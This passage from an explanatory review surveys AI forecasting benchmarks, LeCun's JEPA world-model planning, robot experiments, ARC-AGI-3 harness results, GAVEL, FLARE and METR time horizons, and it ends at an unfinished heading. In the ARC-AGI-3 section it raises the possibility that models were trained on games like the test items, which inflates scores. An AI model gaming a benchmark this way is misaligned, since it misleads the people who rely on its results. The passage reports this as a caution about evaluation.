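ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with people using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen, the average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Forecasts of 60% or 100% for the same events would each have averaged 0.20, so the score rewards honest probabilities. ForecastBench also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, because forecasters don't all answer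 the same ones.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses logarithms to score people in its tournaments against one another. If one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and everyone else gives it 50%, the first gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 47 points, if the event happens and loses about 92 if it doesn't.

Models have caught up quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that people were still ahead, and projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that by July the institute had found AI systems probably level with skilled human forecasters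 on ForecastBench, meaning that the difference was too small to detect statistically.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. The trading profits that some AI forecasting companies report are weaker evidence, since people who lost money with similar systems have less reason to publicise it.

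The best entrants are language models in a harness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%. Other systems combine models from several companies that debate the answer. Developers can also have a system forecast past events using only the information available beforehand, then adjust the harness based on the results. The advantage of the harness may be temporary, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

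### Forecasts and plans

These results are good evidence that language models can combine information to predict new events, which they couldn't do just by looking up stored answers. They provide much less evidence about planning. A tournament supplies the question, the deadline and the possible answers, and the forecast rarely affects the outcome. A planner has to think of possible actions, predict what each would cause, even if nobody has tried it, and then repeat both steps from each resulting situation.

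Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash, come closer to this. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is working on a benchmark to measure the gap. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be enough for a decision. If a coming recession makes both a Democratic victory and a crash more likely, the two will tend to occur together even if the election result has no effect on the market, and the drug in the hospital looked harmful for the same reason.

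## Planning with a learned world model: LeCun's proposal

To choose between actions, a planner needs to predict what would happen if it took each one. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a system built around a module that learns to make such predictions. LeCun calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas are older; his contribution is to combine them.

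### Five modules and a planning rule

The perception module turns images and other input into a latent representation of the current state, from which the world model makes its predictions. The cost module scores how bad each state is for the system. Designers fix one part, the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. In a robot, it might cover overheating or a low battery. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs, so the system doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. The actor proposes actions, and the memory stores past and predicted states with their costs. LeCun adds a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task.

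Let s[t] be the state at step t, a[t] the action and C(s) the cost of a state. The world model computes

s[t + 1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]),

and the actor looks for the actions a[0], …, a[T − 1] that minimise the total predicted cost

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h and will be in a sharp bend after three steps. At each step it can keep its speed or slow down by 20 km/h. The cost module adds 1 point per step for every 10 km/h below 80, and 100 points for a skid. The world model predicts a skid if the car takes the bend at more than 40 km/h.

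| Actions | Predicted speeds | Total predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | 80, 80, 80 | 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Slow, slow, keep | 60, 40, 40 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 |
| Keep, slow, slow | 80, 60, 40 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 |

The last plan scores best of the eight possible plans. The car carries out only the plan's first action, which is to keep its speed. It then observes the road again and makes a new plan, because the first forecast may have been wrong.

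A real car has far more than eight options, so LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. The actor can then calculate how braking slightly harder at each step would change the total cost, and adjust the plan. For choices that don't vary smoothly, such as turning left or right, he allows other kinds of search. Engineers have used this planning procedure, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s, but with equations that people wrote down. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost.

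Planning this way is slow, and because the system has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun proposes training a separate module to imitate the finished plans. The system can then act without planning, as an experienced driver brakes for a bend without thinking. He compares acting this way to Kahneman's System 1 and planning to System 2.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

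The world model is the hardest part to build. One way to train it is to have it generate the next frames of a video, but most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable and irrelevant to any plan, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A network that minimises its average error in pixels also blends possible futures together. If a pen balanced on its tip may fall left or right, the network will predict a faint pen on both sides. A language model avoids this by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next image.

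LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns both the visible part of a video, x, and the hidden or future part, y, into latent representations. A predictor P then tries to get from one representation to the other, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target:

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

The encoder is free to leave out the leaves, because training never asks the network to draw them.

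But it can also leave out everything else. If the encoder gives the same list of zeros for every video, the prediction error is always zero, but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it. One is to compute the target with a second copy of the encoder, whose settings are a running average of the first copy's earlier settings. Training adjusts the first copy and the predictor to match the target, but doesn't directly adjust the target to match them. A constant output would still give zero error, but in practice training doesn't usually produce one. Another method, VICReg, adds a penalty if any number in the representation varies too little between inputs, or if several numbers carry the same information. A constant output gets the full penalty for lack of variation. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun and colleagues presented in March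 2026, uses a single penalty that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread.

An encoder that avoids collapse can still lose important information. A driver can't predict whether a child will step off the kerb, but has to allow for the possibility. LeCun's design therefore calls for a world model that can predict several possible outcomes. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that existing JEPA world models predict only one outcome, and proposes a version that predicts a range of outcomes and their probabilities.

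### A trip to Paris

The hierarchical version, H-JEPA, stacks several such models. Higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail. In talks, LeCun explains it with a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris by planning to be at the airport and then on a plane. The next level takes "be at the airport" as its goal and plans to be in a taxi. Below that, the system has to reach the street, which starts with getting up from a chair, and the lowest level controls the muscles.

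Each level passes a desired state to the level below, which tries to minimize its distance from that state. The top level can plan the trip without specifying which taxi will come, and the lowest level can control the muscles without any information about the flight. Planning for later stages can also wait, so the traveler doesn't have to plan the walk to the gate before leaving the office.

To come up with this plan, a learning system would have to discover that, of all the places a person could go from an office in New York, the airport is a useful intermediate state. The plan seems obvious to people who already know what airports are for. LeCun's 2022 design allows for hierarchical planning and gives the configurator the job of setting subgoals, but it leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into them, which is the difficulty Russell calls the most important.

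### V-JEPA 2: a robot with one level

Meta, where LeCun then worked, ran the largest test of a single-level version of his proposal. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the latent representations of those parts.

In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm that people steered remotely. The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no rewards or task descriptions. The predictor learned from the recordings how the arm's movements change the representation.

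Users give the robot a task by showing it an image of the goal. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the representation of that image, without scoring the states along the way. It samples hundreds of random candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near them and repeats this several times. The arm carries out one action, which moves the gripper at most about 13 centimetres, and then the planner runs again.

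The researchers tested the robot in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran each task ten times in each one. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations. The table shows the average success rates in per cent.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65 / 25 | 15 / 0 |
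| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75 / 75 | 15 / 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80 / 65 | 15 / 10 |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little. For example, the robot appears better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although it has to grasp the cup to pick it up.

For pick-and-place, people divided the task into three subgoals and gave the robot an image of each: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished task. Software switched from the first image to the second after four steps and to the third after ten more. The robot had to plan only the movements for each part.

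Another comparison tested whether latent prediction is better than generating video. The researchers adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to the same robot data, and both planners looked only one action ahead. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. The difference in speed supports LeCun's argument. The success rates are less clear evidence, because Cosmos compared only a tenth as many candidates in each round, and Assran and colleagues believe nobody had previously reported using it to control a robot.

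The method was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions before choosing one that worked. Meta researchers presented V-JEPA 2.1 in March 2026 and reported that it improved the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

### Adding a second level

Without the intermediate images, the same planner fails. To place a cup on a target, the gripper first has to move away from the target to fetch the cup. Because the planner only looks for actions that make the scene look more like the goal image, it moves the gripper straight to the target and leaves it hovering there without the cup (French Tech Journal, 2026).

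*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, adds a second world model that predicts further ahead. Both models use the same encoder, so either can understand a state that the other predicts. In training, the method works like this:

1. It takes a recording of a robot and picks a few states from it as waypoints.
2. An action encoder compresses all the movements between two waypoints into a short list of numbers, called a macro-action. For the robot arm this list has four numbers.
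3. The upper model learns to predict the next waypoint from the current one and the macro-action.

To plan, the upper level searches for a sequence of macro-actions that should end at the goal. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the subgoal for the lower level, which searches for movements that lead there. The robot carries out the first movement, then both levels plan again. This is a small version of the Paris trip. Unlike HRM's slow module, the upper level has to give the lower one a target.

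The robot experiment used a single goal image and 50 trials for each object. The one-level planner never succeeded with the cup or the box, while the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. With drawers, the two-level planner raised success from 30% to 70%. When people supplied an image of the grasp as a subgoal, both planners reached 80% with the cup and the box. The original world model could therefore predict well enough, but the one-level planner lacked subgoals. This is some of the clearest evidence for the critics' claim about hierarchy, because the experiment held the lower world model fixed and changed only how the system planned.

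The clearest comparison at matched size comes from Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The table shows the percentage success rates by the number of time steps between the start and the goal in the original recording.

| Planner | Parameters | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 44 million | 84 | 55 | 17 |
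| One level, enlarged | 98 million | – | 35 | 15 |
| Two levels | 94 million | 89 | 78 | 61 |

Making the one-level model larger didn't help, so the second level's advantage doesn't come from extra parameters. At 50 steps, the two-level planner could match or beat the one-level planner with as little as a third of the computation.

One reason is that the upper model needs fewer predictions to see equally far ahead, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound. On robot videos, the lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead and the upper model beyond about a second and a half. Compressing the actions was also essential. In a simulated maze, the two-level planner solved 83% of the hardest tasks with macro-actions but only 37% when the upper level had to search over complete lists of movements. The one-level planner solved 44%, so without compression the second level was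 no help at all. (Another table in the paper puts the one-level planner at 63% on these tasks, which would make the second level's advantage in the maze much smaller.)

### How small the tasks are, and who chose the levels

These tasks are long by the standards of the field but far shorter than even Russell's drive to work. Each prediction in Push-T covers five time steps, so the 75-step version takes about 15 predictions at the lower level and at most five at the upper one. Its world contains only one block and one disc, and the model trained on 18,500 recordings of the same game. The mazes have eight cells on each side. On the real robot, the upper level learned from clips of no more than four seconds and planned two macro-actions ahead.

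The researchers also fixed the number of levels at two and picked the waypoints at random or at regular intervals. In the maze, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 50% with a waypoint every six time steps to 78% with one every 12. The system chose each subgoal itself, which the older methods mostly left to a designer. But it had no way to discover that a task needs a third level, or that the moment of grasping makes a better waypoint than the moment before it. The paper suggests that methods for discovering skills or subgoals could replace the random waypoints.

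A second level doesn't automatically help, either. When other researchers added one to LeWorldModel, the upper level often chose subgoals that looked promising in its own predictions but were poor targets for the lower level. The lower level did well when given real future states as subgoals, so even in a world with one block, finding good subgoals is harder than reaching them. Restricting the search to macro-actions like those in the training recordings improved success on the longest Push-T tasks by about 15 percentage points.

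### Twenty hours at the wheel

LeCun's main argument that machines are missing something is that they learn much more slowly than people. He points out that an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems remain far less reliable than people even after enormous amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials. He attributes the difference to the world model the teenager already has. She knows without trying it that a car will skid if it goes into a turn too fast.

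Twenty hours is a low estimate for learning to drive. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency says learners need 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice on average. New drivers also aren't very good. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Still, tripling the estimate would hardly weaken the argument, since machines have needed thousands of times more hours.

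The stronger reply is that the teenager has been learning for 17 years. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours of seeing, moving and being driven around. Evolution has also shaped her brain, though nobody can measure that contribution in hours. A fair comparison would let a machine learn in advance too, and count only the practice after that. Language models already do well on that measure in some areas, such as the ARC puzzles.

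LeCun accepts the point about prior experience and uses it in his own argument. In talks he estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 10^14 bytes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The dispute is about what a machine should learn from beforehand and how. A machine that learns one skill slowly from scratch may lack only the right earlier experience, so its slowness doesn't prove that the field lacks an architecture.

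V-JEPA 2 offers a rough test of LeCun's answer. It trained on about ten times as many hours of video as a 17-year-old has been awake, then on up to 62 hours of robot recordings, about three times LeCun's figure for a learner driver's practice. After this training, it placed a cup correctly in 16 of 20 trials, with people supplying the subgoals. That is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar laboratory, but it learned far more slowly than a teenager does. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has also spent 17 years using her hands.

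### Cars and household robots

Driverless cars have improved a great deal since LeCun wrote. Waymo, Google's sister company, said in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. In a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers in the same places. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines are far from human reliability.

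The claim about learning speed holds up better. Waymo's cars rely on years of recorded driving, vast numbers of simulated miles, detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, and the company offers rides only in areas it has prepared for. In 2023, Dawid and LeCun listed Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, among the things society still lacked, and nobody sells one yet. LeCun can still say that machines don't learn to drive as people do, even if they drive well judging by results.

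Household robots, also on that list, are further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores that NEO couldn't yet do, 1X planned to have an employee control it remotely. A home is in some ways harder for a machine than a road, because every kitchen is different and the robot has to handle objects rather than avoid them.

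Some of the best results come from models that build on language models. Physical Intelligence, an American company, showed in April 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household tasks, and the rest included data from other robots and the web. The model first outputs the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. π0.5 therefore also plans at two levels, but its upper level uses words, and people labelled subtasks in the training data.

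*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compared its two-level planner with a version of π0.5 on a robot arm. The planner placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%, against 68% and 36% for the π0.5 version, and it had trained on about 1/77 as much robot data. The comparison is loose because one system got its goal in words and the other got an image. Even so, LeCun's approach did at least as well on these short tasks with much less robot data.

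### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build such systems at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, said the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months. AMI Labs planned to release its code openly. Michael Rabbat, who helped develop V-JEPA 2, leads the company's work on world models.

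AMI wants to build systems that have lasting memory, can reason and plan, and remain controllable. It hopes to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers, and eventually to develop a "universal world model". The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported that LeCun gave no date for the first one.

AMI has done less published work than it is sometimes credited with. French Tech Journal counts the two-level planning paper as AMI's research, but the paper itself lists Meta and its academic partners and notes that some of the work took place at Meta. V-JEPA 2 also came from Meta, before AMI existed. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported that the leading world-model companies, including AMI, were keeping much of their progress secret, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a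 lot of secrets* (2026). Outsiders have therefore mostly had to judge LeCun's design by the earlier experiments, which used cups, boxes and T-shaped blocks.

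## Unfamiliar games and long projects: ARC-AGI-3 and agent tasks

In most of the tests so far, somebody told the system what to achieve and how its world works. The planning competition supplied every rule in PDDL, and the robots that moved cups got a picture of the goal. A person with an unfamiliar gadget usually has to find out what to do with it and how it works. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of that situation. The earlier ARC puzzles came with worked examples and required an answer, but the new test consists of small computer games in which the player has to explore, predict the results of actions, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it.

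### A game without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. An AI model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", so players need little more than a basic grasp of objects, shapes and physics.

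The first level of each game is easy and mainly lets the player discover the controls. In an invented example, the screen shows a blue square, some grey walls and a yellow ring. The player presses a key and the square moves up. When the square touches the ring, a gap opens in a wall, and the player guesses that rings open doors. On the next level, touching a ring opens one door and closes another, so the player has to revise the guess and visit the rings in the right order.

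ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The often-quoted claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

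### How the score counts efficiency

A player who keeps trying things at random may eventually finish a level, so the score depends on the number of actions. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and a model takes *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)². By this formula, a model that took 100 actions where people take 10 would score 1%, though ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time before each move.

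Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people do gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on each of them, it gets 10%.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A model could get about that much by finishing the first level of five games at the human pace and nothing else. The best scores then rose quickly:

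| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's context management (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the run with the provider's software, so the later scores probably come from similar runs. Other models are still far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Unless the harness caused that gap, skill at puzzles that come with examples is not enough for these games.

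### What each harness supplies

In the standard harness, a model sees the current screen and a record of earlier screens, its moves and its visible replies. The harness discards the model's private chain of thought after every move. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so this limit leaves room for at most 42 screens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. To remember anything from the beginning of a game that long, a model has to keep copying it into new notes.

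The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets long, it summarises the older part, a step OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its own products, and any developer can turn them on.

### Who did the planning?

The argument for crediting the software is the size of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness, so changing the software raised the score more than extra thinking did. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models used different harnesses.

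But the adapter contains no rules, maps, search procedures or subgoals for any game. It lets the model remember what it has worked out, just as a human tester who learns that rings open doors still knows it on the next move. The same two settings also helped a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much less. OpenAI reported that they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Astra beat Sol by 55 points in the standard harness, where neither model had this help.

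An odd result in ARC Prize's figures may help explain the gap. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none". Without private reasoning, a model probably reasons more in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, while the low-effort version lost its private reasoning after each move. If so, the standard score partly measures how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

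In the adapter runs, the software seems to have provided the memory while the model did the planning. Memory matters because no system can carry out a long plan without it, and LeCun lists it among the things machines lack.

Some other harnesses contain part of the plan. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that hand-made strategies can help with the games they suit without making a model better at new ones. NVIDIA says its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Outside developers normally have only the public games to test on, so the 30% and the 100% are probably not comparable.

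A harness called PRO-LONG lets the model write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one to predict the patrols and one to compare its predictions with the screen. Search programs are an old idea, and here they did some of the planning. In classical planning, a person has to describe the world to the program first, but Astra wrote that description itself after learning the rules by playing.

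### Understanding the games

Astra's play is hard to explain as trial and error. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Earlier entries relied much more on trial and error. The winner of a 2025 preview contest was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games without needing to model the purpose of those changes.

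Astra also wrote notes in a shorthand it invented. In a game with coloured parts that change length, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The notes mattered because a model in the standard harness has no other way to carry a conclusion from one move to the next, although it can still look at recent screens. ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic world models.

One reservation is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the older puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While reasoning about one of them, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce the problem, but it cannot control what companies train on. It also says that the games are much simpler than the real world,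 because their rules are fixed and their goals are closed. It says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

Astra and the human testers also differed in cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### Household tasks with a checked plan

Household chores require less discovery because the goal, such as a clean plate, is already clear, but they take many steps, and missing one can make the plan fail. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simulated chores such as fetching an object from a closed container or washing a plate. Each instruction in the main test contained two to five separate tasks, and a correct plan needed 18.8 actions on average.

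GAVEL adds an explicit world model in the form of a graph. Its nodes are the robot, the rooms and the objects, and its links record relations such as "inside" or "on top of". People wrote the preconditions and effects of nine actions. The system then works like this:

1. The language model writes a complete plan for each task.
2. The graph model simulates the plan and stops at the first action whose preconditions don't hold.
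3. If the rules imply a correction, the software makes it. For example, if the robot tries to take a cup from a closed cupboard, the software adds a walk to the cupboard and an action to open it. It also adds steps to close containers and switch off appliances.
4. If the rules don't imply a correction, the software reports the problem to the language model, which gets up to five attempts in all.

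LLM-Modulo also checks plans, but it sends every error back to the language model. The table shows the percentage of 100 instructions that each of four models completed.

| Language model | Alone | With GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6 | 99.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of about a quarter when working alone may understate how well it can plan such chores. It wrote a single unchecked plan and could not see the results of its actions or correct them. If each of 19 actions had an independent 93% chance of being right, the whole plan would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also did hardly better alone than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, which suggests that many failures came from small omissions that make a plan fail in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol took 16.5 seconds to plan with or without GAVEL,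 so it seldom needed another attempt, and the software must have made most of the corrections.

The software would not have been enough alone either. A planner that used only the difference between the present graph and the desired one solved 60.2% of the full set of 500 instructions, but failed all 199 that required an appliance, because the difference between a dirty plate and a clean one doesn't include the dishwasher. The language model supplied the step of using the dishwasher, and the graph ensured that the robot opened the door first.

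GAVEL is therefore a working example of planning at two levels, but people wrote the rules for the lower level. The instructions also listed the tasks, which the designers had made independent of one another, so the goals could not interfere with each other as they do in Sussman's three-block problem. The tests covered the logic of the actions but not whether a real gripper could reach the cup.

### Does reasoning look only one step ahead?

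In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, from early 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than missing details. In step-by-step reasoning, they say, a model picks whatever looks best now, whereas planning means judging an action by where it leads. They proved that a system that picks what looks best now can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose one door looks promising but leads to an empty room, while a dull door leads to a prize. A system that judges only the doors always picks the wrong one, and its loss grows with the size of the prize. Keeping several options open doesn't help if enough promising doors push the dull one off the list. Looking one step past each door is enough to find the prize.

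Their main experiments used questions that a system answers by following links through a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They compared four ways of choosing links with the same language models:

- Single step takes the link that scores best now.
- Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring paths.
- Lookahead explores a short way along each path before choosing.
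- FLARE, their own method, simulates many paths, uses the outcomes to revise its opinion of the first step, takes that step and then plans again.

The researchers built traps into some questions, in the form of first steps that looked good but led nowhere useful.

| Method | Fell for the trap (%) | Recovered after its first error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 11.4 |
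| Lookahead | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 29.7 |

Looking ahead clearly helped these models, mostly versions of Llama and GPT-4o. But the proof covers systems that choose by a local score, and Wang, Wu and colleagues define reasoning as choosing this way. A chain of thought can include looking ahead, for instance if the model writes that the left door leads to an empty room and then considers the right one.

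One of the study's results suggests that training can teach a model to look ahead. In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, an agent that acted step by step with ordinary prompting succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. FLARE raised this to 77.8%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. The study is good evidence that ordinary language models choose short-sightedly unless something makes them look ahead, but weak evidence about reasoning models. Astra's later results in ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the study's broader conclusion.

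### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR measures progress on longer work by its "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The number h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, and is much shorter. In METR's original study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With β = 1, the formula reproduces this, since 1/(1 + 15/60) is 80%. It also gives the model only a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

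METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and reported its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The reason is that METR has too few tasks hard enough for the strongest models, so it must estimate the task length at which they would fail half the time mostly from shorter tasks. Suppose it had 20 tasks of eight hours each. If an agent completed 17 of them, a curve with β = 1 would put its horizon at 45 hours. Two more successes would more than triple the estimate, to 152 hours. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve, and a correction METR made in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

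The hours measure how long the task takes a person. An agent may need much less time or take a very different route. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can keep any project going for two working days, and the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

### Help along the way

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

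This need not contradict METR's figures. METR's agents work alone, so a run that needs rescuing counts as a failure, while OpenAI counts a task as a success even if the agent needed help to finish it. OpenAI's tasks also come from daily research, where instructions are often vaguer than in a test. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so the share of all tasks that agents complete alone is lower. If 80% of the tasks succeeded, fewer than 40% of all tasks would have succeeded without help.

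We can't learn much about an agent's planning just by counting human interventions, because they can be of very different kinds. Restoring a lost password helps the agent carry out its plan, but telling it to stop tuning the model and check the data first gives it a subgoal, possibly the most valuable one in the project.

Long software tasks are nevertheless some of the best evidence that models can plan at more than one level. An agent that completes a day's work has to read the code, decide which parts to change, make each change and test it. If nobody divided the task in advance, the agent must have found a workable way to divide it. It can write this plan in words and fill in the details later, as suggested earlier in defence of short hidden plans. But programmers have published many descriptions of how to divide such work, so success in software doesn't show that a model could find good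 subgoals in a field without such descriptions.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that, because nobody tells the player the goal, although the designers have already split each game into levels that build on one another. For real projects, researchers could give one agent the same task with and without a human-written list of subgoals, as the robot experiments with cups and boxes did on a small scale.

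## How soon missing ideas might be found

Several researchers who think new ideas are needed have estimated how long it will take to find them. Most expect success within a human lifetime, but their estimates are often for different events. Some estimate when machines will have human-level ability in every field, and others estimate only when there will be a convincing plan for building such machines.

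### Predictions with dates

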